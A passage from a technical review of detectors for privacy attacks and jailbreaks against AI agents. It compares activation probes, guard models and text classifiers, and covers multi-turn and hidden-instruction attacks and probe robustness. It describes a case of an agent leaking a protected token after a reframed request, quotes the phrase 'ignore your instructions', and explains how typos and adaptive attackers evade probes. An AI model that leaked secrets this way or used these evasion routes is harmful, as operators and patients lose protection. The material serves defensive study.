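| User messages scored together | Human-written attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Crescendo attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Human-written attacks, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
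| 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

On Llama, each added message worsens detection or leaves it about the same. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution, meaning that the gradient of a long text mixes the one revealing message with many ordinary ones. On Qwen, detection works best with the full history, but every score is so close to chance that the ranking means little.

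Differences between the attacks probably explain much of the disagreement between the two papers. In Qiu and Li's data, the instruction is split across messages, so no single message contains it. In the other test, over a quarter of the human-written attacks are direct requests, which a single message can be enough to detect. Insurance agents who ask outright for the psychiatric history resemble these direct requests, while mosaic attackers resemble Qiu and Li's split instructions. An operator would want a detector that scores both single messages and the accumulated history and takes the highest score, although each extra score is another chance for a false alarm.

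The most worrying result is in the Crescendo column, where an AUROC of 0.31 means that successful attacks usually scored lower than ordinary conversations. The attackers wrote in neutral, formal language, and the unsafe content appeared in the agent's replies, which this detector leaves out. Qiu and Li also score only the user's messages. A probe that reads the activation at the end of the conversation has an advantage here, because the agent's earlier replies can influence that activation.

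Sheta and colleagues also replaced the real benign conversations with 183 generated by a language model. With three messages scored together, AUROC on the human-written attacks rose from 0.76 to 0.98. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the generated conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones. Kulkarni's detector showed a very similar pattern, though it reads a different signal and used a different collection of real conversations. Das and Fioretto's benign conversations appear to be generated too, so their false positive rates may be a poor guide to the rates for real callers.

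## Accuracy compared with text-level classifiers

Das and Fioretto report that probes make far fewer mistakes than text-level classifiers, even though both start from the same words. On the insurance data, they compared their probes with Meta's guard model Llama Guard 4, a probe built from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and a set of "firewalls" that Abdelnabi and colleagues proposed in 2025. The firewalls are language models that filter the user's messages, the data available to the agent and the agent's replies. They follow policies that a language model wrote based on earlier simulated conversations.

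| Test | Detector | Attacks missed | "Utility tradeoff", as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages (Qwen 2.5 7B) | SAE probe | 0% | 0.0054% |
| | Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 75.69% |
| | Linear probe | 0% | 0% |
| Conversations (Qwen 2.5 32B) | Firewalls | 2.5% | 100% |
| | Llama Guard 4 | 65% | 100% |
| | Probe using cumulative drift | 0% | 0.05% |

The probes look almost perfect in these results, while the text-level detectors look almost useless. Some of that gap is probably real, but the figures have several problems.

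### What the figures count

Das and Fioretto define the utility tradeoff as the false positive rate, but the 100% in the firewalls' row is a drop in completed tasks. The data firewall hid every key item in the patient's file, including those the claim required, so the agent's completion rate on benign tasks fell from 100% to 0%. That drop makes the system useless to an honest claims handler, but it doesn't measure how often the firewalls flagged an honest message.

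Hiding the file may also explain why so few attacks succeeded, because an agent can't leak information that isn't in its input. The 2.5% figure counts only attacks that got past the filter and then violated privacy, while the probe's figure counts every attack it never flagged. Testing the input firewall alone would have given a fairer comparison of the two methods.

The very small percentages have a different problem, which is that the test set is too small to produce them. The test half contains 20 benign conversations, so one false alarm would give a rate of 5%. Even if their 400 turns were counted separately, one false alarm would give 0.25%, still five times the printed 0.05%. The 0.05 is most likely a fraction printed in a column of percentages. An appendix mentions one false positive for the same kind of probe on the same model and scenario, which supports this reading. The false positive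 rate would then be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 25%.

The SAE probe's 0.0054 also makes more sense as a fraction, which would mean about 13 false alarms among 2,400 benign test messages. That is closer to the roughly 20 errors implied by its accuracy, but it still doesn't match.

The probe's advantage over the firewalls in catching attacks is too small to mean much. A detector that misses 2.5% of attacks would still catch all 20 in the probe's test half about 60% of the time. The firewalls were apparently tested on more than 20 attacks, since 2.5% is one attack in 40.

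Llama Guard's result on conversations is the strangest. It flagged every benign conversation but only 35% of the attacks, so reversing its verdicts would have caught 65% of attacks with no false alarms. Das and Fioretto's explanation is that each turn of an attack looks innocent, while the guard model ignores whether an honest request is appropriate. This may be right, because an honest claims handler asks directly for a diagnosis or a policy number, while an attacker asks indirectly. But the same model flagged every single-message attack and three quarters of the benign messages, so it's surprising that it flagged nothing in most of the 20-turn attacks.

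### A trained probe against an untrained guard model

Even with corrected figures, the comparison would be uneven because the probe was trained on the insurance scenario, while Llama Guard received only the directive as input.

The guard model's 75.69% false positive rate is equivalent to flagging about 30 of the 40 benign prompts, so it evidently made little use of the directive's list of permitted items. This is decent evidence against using a general guard model for this task without adapting it. It can't show that activations are better than text, because the two detectors differ in training as well as input.

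The comparison lacks a text-level classifier trained on the same examples. A simple word counter would have been enough to start with, and it might do very well because the malicious insurance prompts target only four attributes. A word counter trained on matched pairs did very well in Schwarz's study.

Das and Fioretto include one test in which they expect text filters to fail. They told the agent to shift every letter of its reply three places along the alphabet, so that an output filter would receive only gibberish. The probe still separated malicious from benign messages at all but the earliest layers, though with a somewhat smaller gap between their scores. But a text-level classifier that reads the user's message would be unaffected, because that message isn't encoded. The result favours filtering inputs over outputs, whether the filter reads text or activations.

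Their mosaic test has a similar gap, since it included no text-level classifiers. On Fractured SORRY-Bench, the probes' accuracy in six models was above 80% after three turns and above 90% at its best. Das and Fioretto argue that filtering the input text can't work against these attacks because each question looks completely benign. That is a good argument against a filter that reads one message at a time, but a classifier that reads all the messages so far can combine the information in them, as Qiu and Li's text-based detector did with instructions split over several turns.

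Activation probes could still have an advantage over text classifiers when training examples are scarce. When the training set was reduced from 250 mosaic and benign conversations to 150, the accuracy of the probe for GPT-OSS 20B fell by at most two percentage points at all but two turns. A large text model might need more examples than that to learn the task. Training one on the same small sets would test this.

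### Privacy filters that Das and Fioretto left out

Several other text-level tools are designed specifically for privacy. Some, such as OpenAI's Privacy Filter (2026) and IBM Research's PriGuardAgent (2026), check or clean an agent's output. AirGap (Bagdasaryan et al., 2024) instead restricts the data available to the agent.

Das and Fioretto excluded these tools because they aren't input filters. They sensibly prefer input filters because stopping an attack before the agent replies saves the computation needed to write the reply. But the exclusion is inconsistent, because the firewalls they tested also filter data and outputs, and the data filter caused the firewalls' poor result.

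All these tools could have been compared on how many secrets leak and how many honest claims go through, which both matter to a hospital. An output filter might prevent some leaks that an intent detector isn't designed to catch, such as secrets an agent volunteers to an honest user. Das and Fioretto suggest using their probes alongside output filters.

### A word counter that nearly matches a probe

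Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, trained a probe and a text-level classifier on the same labelled examples, a comparison missing from the insurance study. The setting is different: one AI agent holds a secret that its operator has told it never to share, and a second AI agent asks for it as a colleague would, for up to 20 rounds. In each of six workplace scenarios, the secret is a random string that stands for something such as a deployment token, a reserve price or a capacity figure.

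In one conversation, the agent refused for several rounds to share the token and wouldn't even confirm its first characters. The colleague then described the request as a routine handover between agents, and the agent posted the token.

The detectors score each "call", meaning each time the agent runs its language model to produce a reply or use a tool. They have to predict, before the model writes anything, whether its output will contain the secret. Raghav compared three of them:

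- The probe is a logistic regression on the activation at the last token of the input.
- The word counter is a logistic regression on single words and two-word phrases, with the secret masked.
- The monitor is a commercial model called Jev, which reads the conversation, also with the secret masked, and gives the probability that the next reply will contain it. It had no training on the labelled calls.

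Leaks tend to come early, so a detector could score well by rating early rounds as risky. To prevent this, Raghav calculated AUROC only between calls from the same scenario and round. The first results column below comes from new conversations in scenarios used in training. For the other two columns, Raghav trained the probe and the word counter on five scenarios and tested them on the sixth, rotating through all six.

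| Detector | Qwen3-32B, new conversations | Qwen3-32B, held-out scenarios | GPT-OSS 20B, held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor, no task training | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Word counter, trained | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Linear probe, trained | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

In the first column, the probe beats the monitor by 0.23, but the word counter beats it by 0.21. The 0.02 difference between the probe and the word counter has a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.05, so it could be noise. On held-out scenarios, the probe leads the word counter by 0.035 for Qwen and 0.043 for GPT-OSS, and both intervals are just above zero. Raghav concludes that most of the gain over the monitor comes from training on labels, and that activations add a small edge at most.

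This comparison doesn't perfectly separate the effect of training from the effect of using activations, because the monitor and the word counter are different kinds of model. Training the monitor on the labelled calls would isolate the effect of training better. Still, a word counter captures far less of a text's meaning than a language model does, so its large lead is hard to explain without the labels.

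Raghav tested the word counter on the full input and on the latest message alone, then reported the better version for each model, which favored the word counter. For Qwen, its AUROC on held-out scenarios was 0.93 with the latest message and 0.71 with the full input. The six scenarios also share a task template, which probably makes telltale words easier to learn than they would be in a hospital's conversations.

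A simple rule also captures much of the signal. The agent often leaks the secret just after it reads the protected file, and a rule that flags only the call after such a read has an AUROC of 0.83 on Qwen and 0.80 on GPT-OSS. The probe must be using more than this timing, because it still separates leaks from non-leaks among the calls that directly follow a read, with AUROCs of 0.85 on Qwen and 0.93 on GPT-OSS.

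### What the probe catches at a fixed threshold

Two detectors with similar AUROCs can perform differently when false alarms have to be rare. Raghav set the probe's threshold to flag 5% of calls in control conversations, where the other agent never asks for the secret. On the new Qwen conversations, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls (82%) and flagged 5.5% of calls in conversations where the agent kept refusing. The monitor caught 10 of 38 (26%) at a slightly lower flag rate. The word counter also caught fewer leaks than the probe at the same flag rate, so the probe's small advantage in AUROC might matter in practice.

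These rates are per call, and they are much worse per conversation. Of the 51 conversations in which the agent never gave in, 30 (59%) had at least one flagged call, as did 12 of the 19 control conversations. An operator who stopped the agent at every flagged call would interrupt most conversations in which nothing went wrong. A stricter threshold flagged only 2 of the 51 but caught just 10 of the 38 leaking conversations.

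The warning also comes very late, in time to block one reply but not to identify a risky conversation several rounds ahead. When Raghav retrained the Qwen probe to predict whether the next call would leak, AUROC on held-out scenarios fell from 0.96 to 0.75. For predicting whether the conversation would ever leak, AUROC was 0.53, close to guessing.

All these results call for some caution. Raghav worked alone, and AI agents wrote most of the code and drafted the text. The test sets contain few leaks. The secrets are also exact strings, so a simple search of the agent's output would catch every leak, which is not true of the implicit leaks in the insurance scenario.

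### Detecting a leak is not detecting intent

Raghav labels a call by whether the agent leaks. Under Das and Fioretto's intent label, all these pressured conversations would count as adversarial, including those where the agent refused throughout.

The difference in labels could change which detector looks best. The monitor's low AUROC of 0.40 on GPT-OSS comes from comparing calls made under the same pressure. When Raghav compared calls across all scenarios and rounds, the monitor's AUROC was 0.86. With a cutoff set on control conversations, it flagged 98% of leaking calls and 64% of calls in conversations where the agent kept refusing. That 64% is a very high false positive rate under the leak label, but the same flags would be correct under the intent label because the other agent had already asked for the protected material. An untrained text model may therefore be a much better intent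 detector than these comparisons suggest.

Raghav also tested whether the insurance probe uses the operator's directive by replacing it, in saved conversations, with one that permits sharing. The probe's scores hardly moved, with a median change of 0.00 on both models.

The results were similar on new Qwen conversations under a permissive rule. When the agent had just read the secret, the probe flagged 97% of permitted disclosures and 98% of forbidden ones. At other times, it flagged 33% of permitted disclosures and 61% of forbidden ones. In this second case, the probe could be responding to the argument between the two agents rather than to permission, because the agent had often refused before a forbidden disclosure and never before a permitted one.

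These results make it more likely that the insurance probe would flag a doctor's legitimate request. They aren't conclusive, because Raghav gave the probe no training examples of permitted disclosures from which to learn the distinction. The paper recommends such training as the next step for both text classifiers and probes.

### Larger text models

A word counter is a weak example of a text-level classifier. Kramár and colleagues compared their probes for cyberattack requests with three Gemini models prompted to classify the same requests. Their main measure is a weighted error rate, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

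| Detector | Weighted error |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 2.21% |
| The probe they selected, based on attention | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 3.71% |
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 6.18% |

Kramár and colleagues write that their best probes are comparable to the language models, which fits their data better than their other claim, that one probe outperforms all of them. Their table gives that probe an error of 2.50%, higher than that of both Flash and Pro.

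Here the untrained text models do slightly better than the trained probes, the opposite of Raghav's result. One likely reason is that a Gemini model's general knowledge covers much of what a cyberattack involves, but not when a particular agent will give in. The test data also differed from the probes' training data, which hurts a trained detector more than a prompted one. An insurance directive probably falls between these two cases, because the rule is specific to the operator, but a capable model that reads it should be able to identify which requests it forbids.

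The results are more mixed for multi-turn conversations, where neither method is clearly better. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.5% of attacks and flagged 19.7% of benign conversations about cybersecurity, while the selected probe missed 26.3% and flagged 11.5%.

The weakest detector in the table is the one most similar to Das and Fioretto's linear probe, although it averages over all tokens while theirs uses only the last. Their probe may do much better because its task is much narrower. An operator can't assume that a plain linear probe will match a good text model on a broader task.

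Text classifiers can also benefit from training on labelled data and from access to the full conversation. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier trained without access to the agent's activations. A small pretrained encoder turns each message into a vector. A second network then processes the sequence of vectors to detect patterns such as gradual escalation or a return to something the agent refused earlier. It can also use individual words from any message. This design avoids running the whole conversation through one large model as a single long text.

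On 14,038 conversations, 95.9% of those that Hu and colleagues' classifier flagged were jailbreaks, and it caught 92.1% of all the jailbreaks. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 0.94. This was 0.07 higher than that of Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the other detectors they tested, and the false positive rate was half as high. As in Raghav's study, a small model trained for the task beat a much more capable model without that training. Hu and colleagues were detecting jailbreaks, not privacy attacks, but multi-turn probes should be compared with classifiers like theirs.

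Another option is to train the agent itself to reason in writing about the conversation before each reply, as Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) did with Llama-3.1-8B in *TRACE*. The model lists signs of manipulation, compares an innocent explanation of the user's messages with a hostile one, and then answers, answers with caution or declines. Across seven kinds of multi-turn jailbreak, attacks succeeded 14.5% of the time on average, compared with 31.4% under the best competing defence and 74.9% with no defence. The model still complied with 93.3% of harmless prompts in tests of overcautious refusal.

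Miah and colleagues measured successful attacks, so their figures can't be compared with a probe's bypass rate. Their approach is still interesting for privacy, because Sadhu and colleagues found that only models that wrote out their reasoning step by step properly accounted for the rules in their input.

### Pairing a probe with a text model

An operator doesn't have to choose between the two. In a cascade, a probe scores every request and passes the uncertain ones to a text model. If $s$ is the probe's score and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are two thresholds, the rule is

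$$\text{decision}=\begin{cases}\text{allow} & \text{if } s\le\tau_1\\ \text{ask the text model} & \text{if } \tau_1<s<\tau_2\\ \text{flag} & \text{if } s\ge\tau_2\end{cases}$$

A cascade can be more accurate than the probe or the text model alone. Suppose the probe misclassifies 30 of 1,000 requests, and 25 of those mistakes are among the 80 requests it gives mid-range scores. The text model misclassifies 20 of the 1,000, including 4 of the same 80. If the text model decides those 80 and the probe decides the rest, the cascade makes 5 + 4 = 9 mistakes.

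Kramár and colleagues found this pattern with their selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Consulting Flash on about 8% of requests gave a lower error than using either detector alone. Consulting it more often than the best rate raised the error again, which suggests that the probe is more reliable than Flash when the probe's score is extreme. However, the error bars are wide and overlap for most of the options, so the improvement in accuracy is plausible but not established.

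Anthropic also worked on this kind of system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Kramár and colleagues cite it as evidence that probes are a promising way to detect misuse with little compute. Raghav cites it as a precedent for a cascade in which a low-compute detector scores every call and escalates the suspicious ones.

Raghav's own attempt to pair the probe with a text-level detector didn't help. The system stopped the agent only if both flagged the same call. When at most one in 20 refusing conversations could be interrupted, the probe alone caught 10 of 38 leaking conversations and the best pairing caught 9. When the limit was one in ten, the probe alone caught 17 and the best pairing caught 15.

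The two studies combined their detectors differently, which may explain much of their disagreement. Requiring both detectors to agree can remove false alarms, but it also discards every leak the text-level detector misses, which was most leaks at strict thresholds. In the Gemini cascade, the text model can correct the probe in either direction on uncertain requests. That text model was also about as accurate as the probe, whereas Raghav's monitor was far worse.

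Whether the second detector has new information may matter even more. Raghav recommends escalating to a human, a stronger model or a check on the agent's draft reply instead of running another detector on the same input. Liu and colleagues' TrajGuard is consistent with this advice because its second check reads the partial answer.

In the insurance case, the permission check could be the second stage. A model that reasons in writing would compare each flagged request with the directive for the user's role. Das and Fioretto suggest a similar step, in which flagged cases go to a language model supervisor, but they didn't test it.

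## Robustness to new wording, new attack styles and changed models

The insurance probe's near-perfect scores come from a narrow test. The training and test messages came from the same generator, all the attacks sought the same four attributes, and the language model didn't change. In a hospital, callers would word their requests differently, attackers would try other approaches, and somebody would eventually update the model.

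### Holding out a whole dataset

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much a probe's accuracy depends on having training data from the same source as the test data. Fomin collected about 105,000 messages from 17 public datasets. Some datasets contain only attacks, such as harmful requests, jailbreaks, instructions hidden in emails or attempts to extract a password. Others contain only ordinary emails and requests, and a few contain both. The probe, much like Das and Fioretto's, was a logistic regression on the activation at the end of the user's message.

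When Fomin mixed all the datasets and split them at random, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996. Fomin then trained it on all the datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every dataset. AUROC fell to 0.912, so the chance that a random benign message outscores a random attack rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. For three other models, AUROC fell from 0.998 or more to between 0.829 and 0.920. The best cut-off ranged from a 1% to a 73% estimated probability of an attack, depending on the dataset, so an operator can't know in advance which cut-off will suit its own callers.

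The random split is easier because a probe can get the right answer by recognising a message's source. Six datasets contain only attacks and five contain only benign messages, and a separate classifier identified a message's dataset from its activations 89% of the time. Suppose the training data contain business emails, all benign, and role-play prompts that say "ignore your instructions", all malicious. A probe might learn to subtract 3 points for an email and add 2 for "ignore your instructions". This works on new messages from the same sources, but if a new dataset hides "ignore your instructions" in emails, each attack scores −3 + 2 = −1 and the probe classifies it as benign.

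Accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both classes, so this isn't the whole explanation. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and the best raised accuracy by only 0.7 points. One remedy, removing the 16 directions that best identified the datasets, raised accuracy by 21 points on one set of email attacks but lowered it by 34 points on attacks hidden in tool results. This suggests that those directions also carry information about attacks.

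The insurance set avoids the crudest form of this problem because its benign prompts match the attacks in style. But its attacks are still very uniform. The directive forbids disclosing anything about the patient that isn't on a short list of permitted items, while the training attacks seek only four attributes. A probe that mostly detects topics could easily miss a caller's request for a fifth, such as the patient's home address. Das and Fioretto could test this by leaving one of the four attributes out of training, as Fomin does with a dataset.

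Performance doesn't always drop sharply. Dong and colleagues' probes for injected instructions still did well on tasks and attacks absent from training. Their scope was narrower than that of Fomin's probes, which covered everything from requests for weapons to stolen passwords.

### Probes and text-level classifiers by type of attack

Fomin also compared the probe with three text-level classifiers. PromptGuard 2 is a small Meta model that detects jailbreaks and injected instructions. Llama Guard 3 is the predecessor of the guard model that Das and Fioretto tested. The third is a "judge", Llama 3.1 8B prompted to label each input safe or unsafe. The table shows the share of attacks that the probe and each classifier caught. The probe's figures come from the test with held-out datasets, at two cut-offs for its estimated probability of an attack.

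| Type of attack | PromptGuard 2 | Llama Guard 3 | Judge | Probe, 50% cut-off | Probe, 90% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 85.8% | 69.7% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 60.0% | 71.2% | 59.5% |
| Instructions hidden in emails and other text | 37.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| Instructions hidden in tool results | not applicable | not applicable | 21.5% | 99.2% | 91.5% |
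| Extraction of a password | 100% | 15.2% | 31.8% | 79.2% | 68.7% |
| Datasets of mixed attacks | 54.5% | 38.8% | 73.8% | 83.3% | 74.9% |
| False positive rate | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 6.8% | 3.7% |

At the 90% cut-off, the probe has nearly the same false positive rate as Llama Guard but catches far more of every type of attack except openly harmful requests, which Llama Guard specialises in detecting.

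Password extraction is the attack type closest to the insurance case, because the agent's instructions contain a secret that it must not reveal. On this type, how the probe compares with the text-level classifiers depends heavily on how many false alarms the operator can accept. The next table gives the results when Fomin set the probe's threshold to match each classifier's false positive rate.

| Text-level classifier | Shared false positive rate | Extraction attempts it caught | Extraction attempts the probe caught |
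|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.4% | 100% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 15.2% | 54.1% |
| Judge | 4.4% | 31.8% | 63.4% |

(The two tables don't quite agree. In the first, the probe catches 68.7% of these attempts at a false positive rate of 3.7%, and a looser threshold can't catch fewer.)

PromptGuard's perfect score may not show that it can recognize attacks. All 10,114 messages in this category are attacks, and PromptGuard received each one with the same instructions about the secret password, so a detector that reacted only to those instructions would also score 100%. A text-level classifier from ProtectAI may have done the same, since it caught every extraction attempt but only 8% of hidden instructions and none of the harmful requests. In a hospital, the agent's instructions would mention private information in every conversation, so a detector that reacted to them would flag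 every caller. Testing honest messages with the same password instructions would show whether PromptGuard has this problem and whether the probe does too.

At equal false positive rates, the probe caught more instructions hidden in emails and other text than Llama Guard or the judge did, by more than 30 percentage points in each case. But at PromptGuard's false positive rate, the probe caught only 20.5% of them, compared with PromptGuard's 37.3%. Fomin's claim that the probe beats all three text-level classifiers on hidden instructions is therefore wrong for PromptGuard.

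As in Das and Fioretto's comparison, the text-level classifiers weren't trained on the probe's data, so these results don't show whether classifiers generalise better from activations or from text.

Prompted judges have a robustness problem too, because their results depend on the wording of the prompt. Fomin tested the judge on hidden instructions with four different prompts. Detection ranged from 11% to 93%, and the false positive rate from 0.5% to 18.9%. With the best usable prompt, the judge caught 46.0% at a false positive rate of 3.5%, while the probe caught 68.2% at about the same false positive rate.

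Fomin also held out entire types of attack, not just single datasets. Accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, but accuracy on jailbreaks and hidden instructions fell by only about one percentage point, so training on other datasets of the same type had evidently helped little with those two. Das and Fioretto's multi-turn probes did better on unfamiliar styles of conversation. They trained these probes on CMPL attacks and tested them on Crescendo and GOAT, another automated multi-turn attack. At one of two thresholds, the probes caught every attack within five turns, although the attacks still sought the same attributes in the same scenario as in training.

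### Typing errors

A few mistyped characters can affect a probe. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe on activations from Llama 3.1 8B to separate malicious from benign messages, using 168,440 messages from 29 datasets. They then added ordinary typing errors near the end of each test message, changing 3.3 characters on average. The errors included hitting a neighbouring key in one or two words, adding a stray capital, and typing a full stop instead of a question mark.

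At a false positive rate of 1%, the share of attacks the probe detected fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. AUROC reflected little of this loss, falling only from 0.998 to 0.993.

Typos change the final activation more when they are near the end of the prompt. In three models, a typo rotated the activation at the mistyped token by 43° to 56° on average, more than the typical angle between the final activations of two unrelated prompts (34.6° in Llama). The effect faded to less than 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. A typo ten tokens before the end rotated the final activation by only about 5°, while replacing the final question mark with a slash rotated it by 26°. A probe that reads only the last token is therefore most exposed to errors at the end of the message. A more complex classifier at the same token lost 12.5 points, about as much as the linear probe.

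David and colleagues compared two remedies that still use the activation at a single token. The first adds typos to the training messages. The second appends a fixed text of about 30 tokens to the user's message, reads the activation at the end of that text, and removes the text before the agent replies. At the end of the appended text, a typo has mostly stopped affecting the activation, but the activation still reflects what the user asked.

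| Probe | Attacks caught, clean messages | Attacks caught, messages with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Trained on messages with errors | 97.54% | 93.84% |
| Read after the fixed text | 99.26% | 98.65% |

Pooling over the whole message with attention or a maximum also helped. These probes lost only about half a point to errors near the end. With a typo in every second word, they lost about 4 points, while the original probe lost 7. A probe that averaged over the whole message lost 17, because so many of the activations in its average had changed.

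Much of the benefit of the fixed text, which looks like the best remedy, disappeared on unfamiliar data. On seven held-out datasets that contain both attacks and benign messages, it raised detection of attacks without typos from 38.9% to 47.2%, at a false positive rate of 1%. Typos lowered detection by 4.5 percentage points with the fixed text and by 3.5 without it. The text still improved detection overall, but it no longer made the probe more resistant to typos. The low detection rates even on attacks without typos suggest that unfamiliar data is a much bigger problem than typos.

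One of the held-out datasets contains benign conversations in which an AI agent uses tools, and all five types of probe flagged at least 97% of them at the default cut-off. Over half of the other tool-use examples came from datasets of attacks, so the probes may have learned to associate the tool-use format with attacks. A hospital's agent also uses tools to look up records, so its operator should include plenty of the agent's benign traffic in the training data.

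David and colleagues didn't test a text-level classifier, but a word counter would probably be less accurate on mistyped prompts too, since it can't match a misspelt "psychiatric" to the correct spelling. A guard model might be affected less, since a language model judged that the mistyped prompt had been understood as the same request in 94.6% of the clean and mistyped pairs that David and colleagues checked. Das and Fioretto's probe may also be vulnerable to typos, because it reads a single token at the end and language models wrote or refined its training prompts. They could test this by adding typos to their existing test messages.

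### Fine-tuning and numerical precision

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, for example on a hospital's own conversations. It changes the model's weights, so the same message produces a different activation, but the probe's own weights stay the same. For example, a probe with weights 0.5, −1 and 0.2 and a threshold of 2 gives an attack with the activation (4, −1, 5) a score of 4 and flags it. If fine-tuning changes that activation to (2, 0, 4), the same attack scores 1.8 and the probe misses it.

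Das and Fioretto trained probes on Qwen 2.5 7B, a base model that only continues text, and applied them to Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions. Accuracy fell at most layers, and the scores of malicious and benign messages became noisier, but probes at several later layers stayed accurate. Results were similar for a coding version of the same model and for the 14-billion-parameter base and instruct models.

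Turning a base model into an assistant is a larger change than most operators would make, so these tests may overstate the risk of a small update. Still, an operator can't know which layers' probes will keep working without testing them on labelled messages, and an operator who has those messages has nearly everything needed to train a new probe.

Lower numerical precision seems less of a problem. Operators often store a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, which rounds them slightly. Das and Fioretto tested Qwen 2.5 32B at 4, 8 and 16 bits. Probe accuracy was above 90% at all but the earliest layers and 100% in the middle ones, roughly layers 16 to 47. They don't say whether they used one probe at all three precisions or trained a new one for each. If they trained new ones, the test shows that the information survives rounding, but not that an operator can switch precision and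 keep the old probe.

### When fine-tuning weakens the agent too

Fine-tuning can also make the agent itself worse at protecting private information, even when the training data are harmless. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models and tested whether they still chose the appropriate action in PrivacyLens scenarios. After training on 3,000 real customer support examples, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell by 17.1% of its original value and GPT-4.1 mini's by 18.9%. Training on conversations about emotions had a slightly larger effect. Training on maths problems had almost no effect, so fine-tuning alone isn't the cause.

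To isolate the cause, Goel and colleagues wrote two sets of answers to the same office requests. In one set, the assistant used, without asking permission, any information it could access, and in the other it asked first. Accuracy fell by 70.2% on average after training on the first set and by less than 1.5% after training on the second. This is good evidence that the models had learned to treat all available information as free to use, although none of the training answers violated anyone's privacy.

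An operator could easily overlook this. After fine-tuning on the support and emotional conversations, the models' scores on a test of harmful agent tasks changed by at most 2%, and their common-sense reasoning stayed the same or improved.

Goel and colleagues also computed the direction from leaky to privacy-preserving answers in the activations of each layer of Llama 3 8B, before and after fine-tuning for helpfulness. The two directions diverged sharply in the late layers and were largely opposite in the last one, with a cosine of −0.75. The equivalent directions for common-sense questions stayed closely aligned. After such fine-tuning, a probe that relied on the original privacy direction in the last layer could start ranking messages in reverse.

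That experiment used only 50 scenarios and one model, and its directions describe the agent's answers rather than the user's intent. The insurance probe might therefore still work after the same fine-tuning. But operators should plan for the worse case, where an update both increases the agent's leaks and weakens the probe, and should test the agent and the probe after every update.

The operator can also reduce the damage to the agent by filtering its training data. Goel and colleagues used the privacy direction to score the training examples and removed the 10% that pushed activations furthest towards leaking. The loss from the emotional conversations then fell from 24.3% to 14.9% for GPT-4o mini, and from 20.4% to 11.1% for GPT-4.1 mini.

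### Scheduling the retraining

Das and Fioretto recommend retraining the probes after fine-tuning, which takes little computation. Fitting their single-message probe for Qwen 2.5 7B took about 2.5 billion operations, while running a model of that size on one token takes roughly 14 billion, by the usual estimate of two operations per parameter. Nearly all the computation therefore goes into running the labelled messages through the fine-tuned model once to get their activations. The labels can stay the same because they depend on the directive, not on the model.

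Multi-turn probes need more care when the model changes, because their training conversations contain the old model's replies, and an attacker would have responded differently to different replies. An operator can start by running the old conversations through the new model but should eventually generate new ones.

Retraining the probe should be part of the release schedule because an outdated probe keeps producing scores without an error message, and the operator may not notice that they have become less accurate. The safest order is to finish the new model, recompute the activations, refit the probe, choose a new layer and threshold, and test the result before any caller uses the model. The operator should repeat the tests after changing the agent's instructions, because the instructions also affect the activation at the end of the message.

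Text-level classifiers have a clear advantage when the agent's model changes, because they still give the same text the same score, although the agent's replies may change. For operators who can't access their agent's activations, Fomin suggests running a smaller open model alongside the agent and reading that model's activations instead. The operator could then update the agent without changing the smaller model. However, the operator would have to run a second model, and the probe would no longer use the agent's own processing of the request.

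### Attackers who adapt to the detector

Attackers who adapt to a detector can evade activation probes, and the probe studies described here provide little evidence of how often they would succeed. Fomin says that testing on held-out datasets doesn't measure this. David and colleagues studied ordinary errors, not errors chosen to defeat their probe. Some of Das and Fioretto's attackers adjusted their messages to the agent's replies, but none optimised an attack against the probe. A bypass rate of zero in their tests therefore doesn't show that the probe would catch attackers who are also trying to evade it.

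## Cost, latency and false alarms in deployment

A probe adds very little computation because the agent already computes the activations to reply. In Qwen 2.5 32B, an activation has 5,120 entries, so the probe's weighted sum takes 5,120 multiplications and 5,119 additions, or about 10,240 operations, the figure Das and Fioretto give for one turn. At two operations per parameter, the model performs about 64 billion operations for every token, roughly six million times as many.

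Following a whole conversation costs hardly any more per turn. Cumulative drift adds up the movements along the probe's direction, and everything between the starting activation and the latest one cancels out:

$$C_t=\sum_{k=1}^{t} w\cdot(a_k-a_{k-1})=w\cdot a_t-w\cdot a_0$$

The system therefore needs only one new weighted sum per turn, however long the conversation is.

### Time and memory

Das and Fioretto measured the costs of three detectors on multi-turn insurance conversations, using Qwen 2.5 32B as the agent.

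| | Probe | Llama Guard 4 | Firewalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per turn | 10,240 | 2.67 trillion | 93.75 trillion |
| Added time per turn | 0.063 ms | 379 ms | 2.82 s |
| Average time for an allowed reply | 6.031 s | 6.412 s | not given |
| Time until the filter stops a request | 632 ms | 549 ms | 1.26 s |
| Memory | 40 KiB | 1.93 GB | over 60 GB |

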